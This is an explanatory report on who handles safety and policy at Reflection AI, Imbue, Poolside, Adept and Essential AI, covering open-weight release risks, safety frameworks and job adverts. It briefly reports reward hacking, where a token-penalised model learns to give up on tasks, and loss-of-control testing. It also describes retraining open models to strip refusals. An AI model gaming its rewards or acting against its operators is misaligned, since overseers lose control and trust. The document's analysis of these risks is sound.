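# Safety and policy posts at smaller US AI model developers: Reflection AI, Imbue, Poolside, Adept and Essential AI

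## The five companies and what counts as a safety or policy post

Reflection AI, Imbue, Poolside, Adept and Essential AI are five US companies, started between 2021 and 2024, that set out to train their own large AI models with far fewer people than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts by training the program on text, code and other data. The developer of a capable model has to decide how to test it for dangerous behaviour, when to release it and what to tell regulators. A large developer can give each of these decisions to someone with a title, but at a company of twenty or a hundred people, outsiders often can't tell who makes them.

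### Who they are

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind and founded Reflection AI in March 2024. Laskin had led reward modelling (scoring answers to guide a model's training) for Google's Gemini models, and Antonoglou had helped create AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go world champion in 2016 (Çıtak, 2025). Laskin is chief executive, and Antonoglou is president and chief technology officer. In 2025 they launched Asimov, a tool that helps engineers understand large codebases, according to the conference page for Chowdhery's talk *RL for Autonomous Coding* (2025). The company now builds open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its stated aim is to "build superintelligence and make it accessible to everyone" (Reflection AI, *Research*).

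Reflection AI released its first model, Beam, in October 2026. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) presents Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that cannot or will not use Chinese models. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, Beam scored about level with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that already had a successor. The company had also agreed in May to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War.

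Imbue is older and has changed more. Kanjun Qiu and Josh Albrecht founded it in 2021 as Generally Intelligent, which its launch announcement described as a research lab for understanding how neural networks learn. Imbue's funding announcement confirms the name change, which Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised on the deal, dates to 7 September 2023. The company raised $200 million that day at a valuation of over $1 billion. At the time, it was training models of more than 100 billion parameters on a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It later raised another $12 million.

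Imbue's current products are much more modest. Sculptor is a workspace for running several coding agents side by side, and Vet catches the agents' mistakes. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using other software.) *Imbue*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer, lists Qiu as chief executive and Albrecht as chief technology officer, and describes a shift in 2026 towards small teams releasing several open software projects.

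Jason Warner and Eiso Kant founded Poolside in 2023. The company builds coding models and a platform for running them inside a customer's security perimeter. Air Street Press' *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1* describes a coding model with 118 billion parameters, of which about 8 billion are active at each step. The model can plan, edit files and run code for hours without a human, and a compressed version fits on a single desktop machine.

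In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the software Poolside used to build its models. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 Poolside staff and invested $1 billion in the company at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*. This comes close to a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company, but Poolside's founders are staying. AI Engineer refers to Poolside's "reported strategic transition" away from developing foundation models, which are large general-purpose models.

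Adept started in 2022 on the idea that a model should operate software for its user as well as talk. Its early model ACT-1 turned typed requests into actions on the user's computer. Adept's launch press release, which announced $65 million in funding, named David Luan as chief executive and Ashish Vaswani as chief scientist, with Niki Parmar also on the founding team. Most of the remaining founders left in June 2024, when Amazon hired Luan and four others in a licence-and-hire deal. AWSInsider (2024) reported that about 20 employees stayed and that Zach Brock, the head of engineering, became chief executive. Brock is the latest chief executive named in public sources as of December 2026, but that information is more than two years old. When Luan left Amazon in 2026, GeekWire quoted a plan "to cook up something new", and no one has reported that he returned to Adept.

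Vaswani and Parmar had left Adept earlier to found Essential AI. Both had helped invent the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models. Kahn (2022), in *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*, interviewed them in July 2022 as Adept's co-founders, when Vaswani was chief scientist and Parmar was chief technology officer. Essential AI's press release names them as its co-founders and gives 2023 as its founding year. Welcome to the Jungle's *Essential AI* profile dates the company's first funding to March 2023, so they made the move at most about eight months after the interview.

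The same profile and Bloomberg Law's *Essential AI Comes Out of Stealth With $57 Million in Funding* (2023) both list Vaswani as chief executive. The company first promised businesses an "Enterprise Brain" that would automate dull office work. Two years later it released Rnj-1, an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters for programming, mathematics and science. The Decoder's *Transformer co-creator Vaswani unveils high-performance Rnj-1 coding model* reports that in Essential AI's own testing, Rnj-1 scored 20.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real programming problems, while a Chinese model of the same size scored 4.5.

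| Company | Founded | Founders | What it builds | Latest model found | Funding or valuation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou | Open-weight models for business and government | Beam 1.0 (October 2026) | $25 billion valuation (April 2026) | Independent; Laskin is chief executive |
| Imbue | 2021, as Generally Intelligent | Kanjun Qiu, Josh Albrecht | Tools for running and checking coding agents | A 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch (June 2024) | $212 million raised in its 2023 round and after; valuation over $1 billion | Independent; Qiu is chief executive |
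| Poolside | 2023 | Jason Warner, Eiso Kant and a third founder | Coding models and agents | Laguna S 2.1 | $12 billion valuation before Nvidia's $1 billion | Independent after the Nvidia licence; founders staying |
| Adept | 2022 | David Luan, Ashish Vaswani, Niki Parmar and others | Agents that operate office software | Fuyu-Heavy, a model for text and images (January 2024) | $65 million at launch; later valued at over $1 billion | Last known chief executive is Zach Brock (2024) |
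| Essential AI | 2023 | Ashish Vaswani, Niki Parmar | Open-weight models for code and science | Rnj-1 (December 2025) | About $65 million raised by December 2023 | Independent; Vaswani is chief executive |

"Smaller" needs some care. Reflection AI's valuation roughly tripled in six months, from $8 billion in October 2025 to $25 billion in April 2026, and it has signed for $7.3 billion of computing capacity with SpaceX and Nebius, a cloud provider. The forecasting firm FutureSearch puts its spending on the SpaceX contract alone at roughly $150 million a month. At that rate Reflection gets through the whole of Essential AI's known funding in about two weeks. (Either side can end the SpaceX lease on 90 days' notice, so the headline figure overstates what Reflection is bound to pay.)

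Reflection is small next to OpenAI but larger than Adept, which has about twenty people, so an excuse that is valid for Adept may not be valid for Reflection. A company can also be small by one measure, such as headcount, and large by another, such as money or computing power. This matters because several laws set their thresholds by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

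### Open weights and safety documents

"Open-weight" is a more exact term for models like Beam than "open source", which news reports usually use. The developer publishes the model's parameters, or weights, but may keep the training data and methods private. The most important consequence for safety is that the developer cannot recall such a model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add a filter soon after a problem appears. Once other people have copies of the parameters, the developer can only publish a better version and hope that they switch to it.

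No provider has served Rnj-1, Essential AI's open-weight model, through OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects users to models, since 23 July 2026, according to OpenRouter's *EssentialAI* page. That closes one convenient way to reach the model but doesn't affect anyone who has already downloaded it. For an open-weight developer, safety therefore depends almost entirely on the decision to release a model and on whoever advises on that decision.

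Safety frameworks and safety reports can show how a company makes that decision. A safety framework is a published document that lists which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It covers the company's models in general, including future ones, while a safety report gives the results of safety tests on one model. A company can publish one without the other, but readers of a framework alone can't check whether the company follows it, and readers of a report alone can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

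The benchmark scores that accompany nearly every launch are neither safety reports nor safety frameworks. Rnj-1's score of 20.8, for example, measures how well the model fixes software. A safety report would cover questions such as whether the model helps a novice break into a computer system or does damage when left to work alone. A company's statement that it cares about safety, however sincere, is not a framework if it doesn't commit the company to any tests or consequences.

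### Four jobs behind two titles

Titles like "head of safety" and "policy lead" blur at least four jobs, and the people who do them can decide quite different things.

- Technical safety research is experimental work on how models misbehave and how to prevent it. The researcher decides which tests to run and how to read the results.
- Someone has to write and enforce the rules on product use, which say what customers may do with a model. That person can refuse a use or cut off a customer.
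- Government affairs covers dealings with lawmakers and regulators. Its head can decide what the company says about a bill, usually with the chief executive's agreement, and has no say over the model itself.
- Compliance or risk management checks that the company meets its legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer can hold up a contract or a launch until the paperwork is right.

A safety lead is the person responsible for testing a company's models for dangerous behaviour or misuse and for advising on their release. Someone who publishes good research on model behaviour but is not consulted before launches is a safety researcher, not a safety lead.

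A policy lead is responsible either for the company's dealings with lawmakers and regulators or for its rules on how its models may be used. These are separate jobs, so it is worth checking which one a given "policy" person does. Compliance staff don't count as safety or policy leads unless their work includes testing models. Reflection AI may well employ people to meet the Department of War's security requirements, but that alone would not give it a safety lead.

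Open weights also give a developer less control over how its model is used. It can cut off a customer who reaches the model through its servers, but not someone running Laguna S 2.1 on their own computer. In that case, enforcing the rules on use depends on the licence terms and the company's willingness to sue.

Imbue's funding announcement divides the company's safety work into engineering, understanding and regulation. The first two (agents that reason in plain language, and a theory of how deep learning works) are technical research. Under regulation, Imbue wrote that it builds tools to help policymakers make sense of regulatory proposals, which is closer to making a product for legislators than to lobbying them. The list doesn't include compliance or rules on product use, and it doesn't name anyone responsible for any of the three areas.

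### What counts as evidence of a post

Four kinds of public evidence bear on whether someone holds such a post. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. The company's own announcement or staff page. The company knows whom it employs, and here it has chosen to tie a name to a title.
2. A signed document or testimony, such as a letter to a regulator that carries the signer's name and position. This is good evidence for the day of the signature and gets weaker as time passes.
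3. Identification in the press, where a reporter gives a person's title, sometimes at second hand.
4. A job listing.

Any of the first three can show that a post is named, meaning that a public source identifies its holder by name. If the only evidence is a job listing, the post counts only as advertised.

Even the highest-ranked sources can be out of date, so each needs a date beside it. Imbue's funding announcement, last updated in June 2026, still describes the 10,000-chip cluster and the very large models in the present tense, though the company now works on developer tools. An early 2025 copy of Adept's careers page still advertised jobs building "best-in-class foundation models" more than six months after most of the company's founders had left.

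Second-hand accounts have a different weakness because they can introduce small errors. Wilson Sonsini's notice about Imbue describes one investor, a co-founder of the note-taking software Notion, as a co-founder of "Norton". Kahn's article on Adept misspelled two founders' names and had to be corrected. Sources also disagree about who runs Poolside. AI Engineer lists Warner and Kant as joint chief executives, while Dina calls Kant the chief executive and does not mention a second. These slips do little harm when other sources can correct them, but a safety lead at a small company may appear in a single article, with nothing to check it against.

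Job listings, including Reflection AI's, are the easiest evidence to over-read. A listing proves that the company wanted the role on the day it posted the advertisement, and the wording shows what the company thought the role involved. It does not prove that anyone holds the role, and it can even mean that the last person to do the job has quit. The company may have hired someone the following week without announcing it, run out of money for the post, or found no one suitable. A listing's removal is just as ambiguous, since companies take listings down both when they fill a job and when they give up on filling it.

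Finding no named holder proves even less. At a company the size of Adept, the chief executive might test every model personally and never mention it on the website. "No named holder found" means that no name appears in public sources, and someone may still be doing the job well. But a customer or regulator cannot tell from outside whether anyone is doing it.

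## Reflection AI and Essential AI: open models and who handles their safety

Reflection AI and Essential AI both release open-weight models, but Reflection has disclosed much more about its safety and policy work. It has published two safety documents and advertised at least five jobs that involve some safety or policy work, and it argues that openness itself makes models safer.

### Why Reflection thinks open models are safer

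Reflection AI's mission statement, which Forlini quoted at Beam's launch, makes the argument most plainly. It says open systems are safer because "when systems are open to inspection, more researchers can identify vulnerabilities" and then improve the safeguards. The company traces its approach to the internet and to Linux, the operating system whose code anyone can read. Thousands of outsiders look at that code, and some notice flaws that its developers missed.

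Researchers who have a model's weights can't read them the way a programmer reads code, but they can measure what happens inside the model as it answers, or retrain a copy to see how quickly it stops refusing requests. Those who can use a model only through a company's servers need the company's permission, and the company may replace the model before their study is finished.

Reflection's other argument is about power. It wants to ensure that superintelligence is "not captured by a few". When Reflection released Beam, its chief executive, Misha Laskin, said, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). A customer who rents a model can lose it if the supplier raises the price or stops offering it, and if a handful of companies own all the best models, everyone else has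 to live with their mistakes. This argument is harder to answer than the argument from inspection, because it holds even if nobody ever repairs a flaw.

Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's chief technology officer, talked about cost rather than risk in a launch interview with Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, but he described a training problem that is relevant to safety. Reflection trained Beam by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, and penalised it for using more tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) than it needed. Antonoglou said that if a team applies this penalty naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up uses the fewest tokens. Reflection dealt with this by doing much more reinforcement learning, with over 100 million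 attempts at tasks in four weeks. Safety researchers worry about the same pattern on a larger scale, where a model earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

Beam also learned skills that Reflection had not set out to teach. According to Constantin, the company found that Beam got better at browsing the web although its training included no browsing tasks. When it had web access, it learned on its own to question other AI models. That is fairly harmless, but it means a list of what Reflection trained Beam to do is a poor guide to what Reflection should test.

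### Why a release is hard to undo

The comparison with Linux fails once someone finds a flaw. Linux maintainers issue a patch, and users install it to protect themselves. The person most likely to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version and can keep using the old copy indefinitely. Anyone with the weights can also retrain or edit the model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

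Reflection would also have little ground to sue someone merely for misusing Beam. Marshall reports that the company released Beam's weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell the work for almost any purpose.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern open-weight models, criticises treating openness as a goal in itself. It proposes tiers of release, in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular setting. This is an awkward fit for Reflection, whose mission is openness and which therefore has a preferred result before any test is run.

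The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. On hacking and biology tasks, GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by a few months at most. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, meaning work that could serve either medicine or a weapon. Beam is roughly on par with GLM-5.2 in coding and reasoning, so whether it refuses such tasks matters too. That parity doesn't prove that Beam is as capable at hacking or biology, and Beam may well refuse far more.

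Reflection could fairly answer that Beam changes little. FutureSearch ranks it tenth among open-weight models on an index of general ability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so someone looking for harmful help could download one of the nine models above it. This is a decent defence of releasing Beam, although a general index may measure dangerous skills poorly. The same defence would be much weaker for a later model if Reflection takes the lead, as it wants to.

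### Reflection's safeguards

Reflection's current advert for safety staff, *Member of Technical Staff*, describes its practical response to the recall problem. The company wants classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests and answers) that are cheap enough for other companies hosting Beam to run. It plans to ship them with guidance on how to respond when they flag something. For models on its own servers, Reflection wants monitoring both during use and afterwards.

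*Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the weights also came with code for customising Beam and tools that measure how a customisation changes its safety guardrails. A hospital that retrains Beam on its own documents could use these tools to check that it hasn't accidentally weakened the model's refusals.

All of this helps people who want to behave well, but someone set on misuse can download the weights and leave out the classifiers. The only item in the advert that directly addresses such misuse is research into safeguards that survive retraining and editing, which Reflection describes as a research problem, not a feature of Beam.

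Reflection does restrict access to some of its products. Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool* describes Laser, which sends AI agents to look for security holes in an organisation's systems and verify what they find. Only vetted security teams can use it, and only for defence. This looks a lot like the tiered release that *Beyond the Binary* recommends, and it is hard to reconcile with a general claim that open systems are safer. The restriction is also limited, because anyone can try to build a similar tool on Beam's published weights.

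### The Open Safety Framework and the Beam Safety Technical Report

Reflection says in its advert for the safety job that it has published its approach in an Open Safety Framework and a Beam Safety Technical Report.

The advert gives an outline of the testing. One group of tests covers what Reflection calls systemic risks:

- biological, chemical, and radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
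- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people running it

The results inform the framework's risk ratings and launch decisions. A separate set, the Iris Safety Evaluations, covers more than 15 categories of harm, including self-harm, child safety, fraud and privacy. Reflection runs these on single questions, longer conversations and tasks where the model acts as an agent. It also checks whether the model refuses too many innocent requests.

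Staff have to repeat the safety checks on quantised versions of the model, which store each parameter less precisely to save memory. Reflection released several such versions of Beam, according to Deutscher. Repeating the checks is sensible because a safeguard that works in the full model may work less well in a compressed one.

Some of the planned tests go beyond questions and answers. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Reflection wants some of these studies to take place in a wet lab, where participants handle real biological or chemical materials. It also has a partnership with Andon Labs in which Beam runs a real business. This is a useful test of an agent because a business runs for a long time, involves other people's money, and has customers who may try to trick the model. The advert contains no results from the trial,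 so readers can't tell from it whether Beam ran the business honestly or competently.

Before a model ships, staff must confirm that it meets Reflection's thresholds for systemic risks and general behaviour. In the advert, Reflection does not state the thresholds, Beam's scores or who approves a release. The advert is therefore good evidence that Reflection has a procedure for testing a model before deciding on release, but no evidence of how close Beam came to failing.

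The advertised job also includes working with independent evaluators and government AI safety institutes before release, but the advert doesn't show that anyone did this for Beam. Readers of the Beam report can look for the kind of detail in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which names the four outside organisations that tested another American open model and describes what each one tested.

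When Reflection unveiled Beam on 5 October 2026, the model was still going through final evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Constantin reports that Reflection had already said it would release the weights that month, and it did so on 16 October. A release is harder to call off once a company has announced it, so whoever is responsible for safety needs enough authority to do so anyway. In this case, the last tests may only have confirmed what the company already knew.

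### The jobs Reflection advertised

Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), dated 13 January, advertised for a Safety Lead. According to a fuller copy of the posting, also titled *Member of Technical Staff*, the Safety Lead would run the red-teaming and check every model against the company's risk thresholds, "serving as a critical gatekeeper for our open weight releases". Applicants had to be willing to make high-stakes decisions about releases and thresholds.

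Reflection AI's *Product Policy Lead* (2026) followed a month later, on 16 February. It describes a job whose holder would write the release criteria, the guidance on how people should use the models and the standards for deciding that a product is ready to launch. Those standards were to "balance capability, safety, and adoption velocity". The holder would also work with a government affairs team to "influence favorable regulatory pathways". The combination is uncomfortable because the person who sets the requirements for release would also be responsible for persuading outsiders that Reflection releases models responsibly, and a strict criterion that delays a launch makes the second task harder.

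Reflection AI's job advert *Research Program Manager* (1 May 2026) sought someone to build the company's evaluation and safety operations "from the ground up", and warned applicants that they would not be joining an established function. The manager would set up the reviews that connect safety tests to releases, arrange outside assessments and tell the company's leaders about open risks. Reflection may already have had good safety researchers, but by its own account it had not yet built the operations to support them about five months before Beam's launch.

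Two more adverts deal mainly with compliance and have no firm date. In one, Reflection AI sought an AI Governance Lead to carry out compliance reviews before each release and build automated checks into the release process. Compliance jobs usually fall outside the definition of a safety lead, but this one comes closer than most because the holder would also test whether a model behaves as its documents claim. That testing is a useful check on the company's honesty, but it is narrower than looking for dangerous abilities.

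Reflection AI's other advert is titled *Manager of Risk & Governance*, but its text describes a "Head of Risk & Trust Governance". The job requires more than 20 years' experience, compared with six to eight for the AI Governance Lead. The holder would keep the company-wide risk register, report on risks to senior leaders and the board, and represent Reflection to regulators on AI safety, so the job is partly a policy lead. The advert does not mention any power over model releases. The holder would also coordinate with a "Head of AI Governance" in the legal department, whom Reflection does not name. The company may have already filled the AI Governance Lead job and given it a more senior title, or it may have been describing a post it still meant to fill.

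The adverts leave it unclear who could stop a release. The Safety Lead is a gatekeeper, but the Product Policy Lead writes the criteria and the AI Governance Lead has gates too. The programme manager writes reports for the company's leadership "so they can make informed decisions", which suggests that Laskin and other executives make the final decision. That is not unusual, but it means a strong job title would not by itself show that a safety lead at Reflection can overrule a founder.

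### Whether anyone holds them

A search of Reflection's job adverts, its research page and press coverage of Beam found no named holder for any of these advertised posts as of December 2026. Testimony, a lobbying filing or an author list on either safety document could still supply a name.

The Safety Lead job was still on offer on 10 June, according to another copy of Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). The current version drops "Lead" from the title. Reflection seems to have changed the title before it rewrote the job, because one copy, Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety Lead*, has the old title at the top and the new one in the text, followed by the same opening duty of running the red-teaming. The new title therefore doesn't show that Reflection had found its lead and was now hiring a team.

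The rewritten job is, if anything, bigger. Reflection now tells applicants, "You will be responsible for the safety of the model." They would also be in charge of the company's policies on harm, a duty missing from the Safety Lead advert. The job board dates this advert to more than six months ago, but it mentions the safety report on Beam, a model Reflection unveiled in October. So the company has probably kept editing the same advert, and it may have hired several people or nobody through it.

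Fast growth could explain some of the confusion, since titles tend to shift when a company expands quickly. FutureSearch puts Reflection's staff at about 230, up from roughly 60 a year earlier. But at that size, Reflection is also large enough to publicly name someone responsible for its safety work.

### Essential AI

Rnj-1, Essential AI's open-weight model, is far weaker than Beam. Reflection reports a score of 80.9 for Beam on SWE-bench Verified, while Essential AI reports 20.8 for Rnj-1. The companies may have tested their models differently, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. A model that fixes about one in five software problems is less useful to a hacker than one that fixes about four in five, so Essential AI probably took a smaller risk in releasing its model. Programming scores are weak evidence about other harms, such as fraud.

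Rnj-1 has 8 billion parameters and can run on a good laptop, while Beam has 501 billion and needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Many more people can therefore run and alter Rnj-1 in private.

The search for office-holders did not cover Essential AI, so it is unclear whether the company has a named safety or policy lead. The first places to look would be a usage policy and any safety section in Rnj-1's model card (the notes developers usually publish with a model).

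## Imbue, Poolside and Adept: founders' views on AI risk and who handles safety

Unlike Reflection AI, Imbue has publicly named a policy lead, Matt Boulos, a lawyer and computer scientist whose title has often included safety too. His work follows closely from the founders' view of AI risk. Since 2022, their main worry has shifted from machines that nobody understands to the companies that own those machines.

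### What Imbue's founders think could go wrong

Kanjun Qiu and Josh Albrecht launched Imbue as a research lab, and they expected to make AI safe by understanding the theory behind it. *Introducing Generally Intelligent* compared AI to bridges and chemical processes, which engineers can't make safe without knowing the underlying theory. AI systems of the time struggled to "extrapolate safely", or behave sensibly in situations unlike their training. The lab planned to find out why before deploying human-level systems. Its investors had accepted that it would have no medium-term commercial milestones, so it faced less pressure than most start-ups to release something early.

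Its first public project, Avalon, fitted this plan. Avalon is a simulated 3D world where AI agents learn to climb, jump and throw. In a launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Generally Intelligent said academics could use it to study how agents learn, without building large models or making the most capable systems more capable.

*Our approach to safety* is Imbue's fullest account of technical safety. Imbue wants agents that are "interpretable by construction", so that researchers can see an agent's goals, its plans and the side effects it expects. If an agent writes out its plan in ordinary language, a person can stop it before it acts. This works only if the written plan determines what the agent does, and the statement offers no way to check that.

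By 2025 Qiu had come to believe that "the core challenge of AI lies in managing how it shifts power" (*Empowering humans in the age of AI*, 2025). AI makes software much more powerful, and by default that power goes to whoever builds and owns the software. Qiu thinks this has already happened with recommendation algorithms, which keep people scrolling through feeds they resent. An agent that reads someone's messages and does their shopping has far more influence than a feed. If its maker earns money from advertising, the agent might steer its user towards sponsored products or play on their emotions to keep them engaged.

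Qiu applies this criticism to Imbue's own early plans. The company first assumed that giving people agents would spread power, then concluded that centrally controlled agents would repeat the problem. Its answer is software that people can build, change and own. Qiu's examples are an agent that tracks local ballot measures and an app that protects her grandmother from scam calls in Chinese.

On The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, transcribed in Imbue's *Closed vs. open AI ecosystems* (2025), Qiu said OpenAI's agent-building tools empower people because they can now make things they couldn't make before. But OpenAI keeps control, she said, because the agents run on its servers and under its rules. Imbue had just experienced this kind of control itself. When it tried to register Sculptor, its workspace for coding agents, with Apple's App Store, Apple banned the company. Getting the ban lifted took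 several days and help from contacts inside Apple. Qiu called the example trivial, but a developer without such contacts might have waited much longer.

This argument is strong partly because it assumes only that companies will keep doing what has made them money, not that AI will become superintelligent or turn against people. It is weaker on misuse. Imbue said in 2023 that its agents should be "conditioned entirely by their end users' goals", but some end users want to defraud people. Qiu proposes laws against manipulative agents, as well as personal agents that filter out unwanted messages. These might work against spam and hidden advertising, but they would do little to stop someone from using an agent to break into a hospital's computers.

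Qiu said on the podcast that technologists should be "ethically, morally responsible" for how their work affects society. Qiu was disagreeing with the host, who had suggested that OpenAI was in some ways not responsible for AI-generated videos once they left its app. By Qiu's standard, Imbue would be equally responsible for misuse of the open software it gives away.

Imbue's users also have less control than the argument requires. Imbue's blog index lists posts from April 2026 about running hundreds of copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in parallel. A user can own and modify the tool that manages those copies but still has to rent the model from Anthropic. Switching to an open-weight model would end that dependence but reduce quality somewhat.

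Qiu has kept to this view as agents have improved. In remarks Imbue published in April 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year agents would start making decisions on people's behalf. She wants an open ecosystem of agents to counter monopoly power in technology.

Albrecht, the chief technology officer, has said less about power and more about supervision. According to Imbue's *Keeping humans in the loop*, he told a conference in January 2025 that engineers and other experts should keep guiding and checking what coding agents produce, mainly because fully hands-off systems give users a poor experience. That reason is sensible, but it stops applying once the agents get good enough. Fifteen months later, Imbue posted a talk on how to run 1,000 agents at once, which is too many for anyone to check closely.

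### Imbue's policies and its positions on legislation

*Our approach to safety*, a two-minute read, is a statement of beliefs rather than a safety framework, because it lists no dangerous capabilities that Imbue tests for and no result that would stop a release. Imbue was already citing the page in June 2023. In the current version, last updated in June 2026, Imbue still tells readers to expect more "over the coming months".

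Imbue also started a public forum called Perspectives. The company said in *Introducing Perspectives* that a fairly small community had too much influence over AI and that it wanted to publish work from other disciplines. The forum can improve the debate without committing Imbue to anything.

A search of Imbue's website found no safety framework or safety report. The company's best opportunity to publish a safety report came in June 2024, when it released five posts about its 70-billion-parameter model. They cover the computing hardware, the tuning of the training process, and tests of language and code understanding. Imbue presented the project as a release of tools, datasets and lessons, so the lack of a safety report matters less than it would for a model like Beam, which anyone can download.

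Imbue has asked for much stricter rules than it has published for itself. In 2023, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms policy, asked how to hold AI developers accountable. Imbue argued in *Our submission to the NTIA's AI accountability RFC* that developers should have to prove their systems are safe before they can release them. It wanted outside evaluators to have access to the systems themselves. It also wanted regulators to be able to shut systems down, since a rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Imbue warned that disclosure rules "can be a decoy" if nothing happens afterward.

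In the same document, Imbue opposed licensing AI systems or creating a federal AI agency "at this stage". It argued that licences would hold back small companies and could make a system look safe when nobody yet knew how to tell. This is hard to reconcile with requiring developers to prove safety before release, because someone has to judge the proof, and a regulator rejecting it is much the same as one refusing a licence.

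To avoid this, Imbue proposed giving the work to existing agencies or outside evaluators, and evaluating only systems above certain thresholds of capability or use. That would exempt most small developers, possibly including Imbue. But the company also told the government not to defer to industry on AI policy, because "governments serve the public but corporations do not".

A year later Imbue backed a bill, California's SB 1047, which would have required the biggest developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and reduce foreseeable risks, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Imbue is one of three start-ups named as supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release from the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode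 Justice and Economic Security California Action. Supporting the bill was consistent with Imbue's NTIA comment, which had asked for binding duties without a licence. Imbue also risked less by supporting it than a company the bill was aimed at would have.

### Matt Boulos's post

Imbue was looking for someone to work on safety and policy before anyone was known to hold such a role there. The launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum mentioned "non-engineering safety related roles", and the blogger Boucher later spotted a listing for an "AI Policy & Safety Researcher" on the company's careers page. Boulos started in March 2023, according to *Matt Boulos*, a profile on The Org, a third-party staff directory. The profile is the only source found for his start date, and nothing shows whether he applied through the careers page listing.

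His title varies by source. Imbue's *The ethical and practical future of AI*, about a talk he gave in November 2024, calls him Head of Policy & Safety. MIT Club of Northern California's *Matt Boulos*, an undated speaker biography from the club that hosted the talk, gives "Head of AI Safety & Policy". In a podcast transcript that Imbue published in August 2025, Qiu introduces him as "our Head of Policy". The shorter title probably doesn't mean that Imbue had dropped safety from the job, because a post on its blog that December calls him Head of Policy in the first sentence but still has "Policy & Safety" under his name.

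Boulos's exact title is unclear, but he says on his personal website that he leads policy at Imbue, and describes designing laws to deal with concentrated technological power and advising policymakers. That makes him a policy lead in the sense of someone who deals with lawmakers. None of the sources describes him testing models or advising on whether to release them, so the evidence doesn't show that he is also a safety lead.

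Boulos most wants a law on access. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) starts from legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's warning that computer code could threaten liberty. Lessig hoped that markets and social norms would limit the danger. Boulos thinks that markets have made it worse and norms have barely helped, which leaves law "as a last resort". He argues that, with the right legal framework, an agent working for its user could counterbalance the big platforms. Qiu's example of such a law is a right for people to get their own data out of the companies that hold it.

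Boulos also represents Imbue in a trade group, the Agentic Futures Initiative, which aims to shape policy on AI agents. In *A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents*, Boulos (2025) announced that Imbue had joined Anthropic, Intuit and four others to launch it. He reasonably said that builders and policymakers need to talk to each other, but two years earlier Imbue had warned the government about industry's influence on AI policy. Boulos may now find it awkward to press for a rule that Anthropic dislikes, because Anthropic is a fellow member and makes a model that Imbue uses heavily.

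The latest dated evidence that Boulos is Head of Policy is from 11 December 2025. Lawfare's undated biography, *Matt Boulos*, says he "currently" holds the post and mentions the Agentic Futures Initiative, so it can't date from long before November 2025. Imbue's policy work seems to be continuing. Its homepage, *Your tools should work for you, not the company that built them*, has a section on policy and advocacy and also advertises Studio, a product from which Imbue was still publishing drafts in November 2026. The search found no report that Boulos had left and no successor. He probably still holds the post, but no dated source from 2026 confirms it.

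Imbue's safety work has changed along with its products. In 2023 the company was training very large models of its own, so questions about who should test a model and who could stop its release applied to it directly. Its current tools rely heavily on models that other companies have trained and tested, but Imbue can control how much those models can access. AI Engineer describes Latchkey, one of Imbue's tools, as a credential layer for agents, meaning software that manages the keys they use to log in to other services. In May 2026 Imbue published a post on fine-grained permissions for agents that use the web. This is useful safety work, and the engineers who build the tools are best placed to do it.

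Those engineers now have a lot of freedom. In a January 2026 essay published by Imbue, Albrecht told staff that the person responsible for a project should be able "to make (or delegate) every decision" about it. Imbue says that by March it was working on a dozen projects with the same number of people it had previously needed for one. Taken literally, Albrecht's rule would let the person who built a tool decide whether to release it, and Boulos would have no veto. This is easier to defend for a program that filters someone's social media feed than for a new large model, so Imbue would need a different rule if it went back to training large models.

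### Poolside

The search did not cover Jason Warner's and Eiso Kant's statements on AI risk, Poolside's model cards and usage policies, its government work, or who holds its safety, policy and security posts, so it is unclear whether the company has a named safety or policy lead. Only its practice of running models inside a customer's own security perimeter can be assessed.

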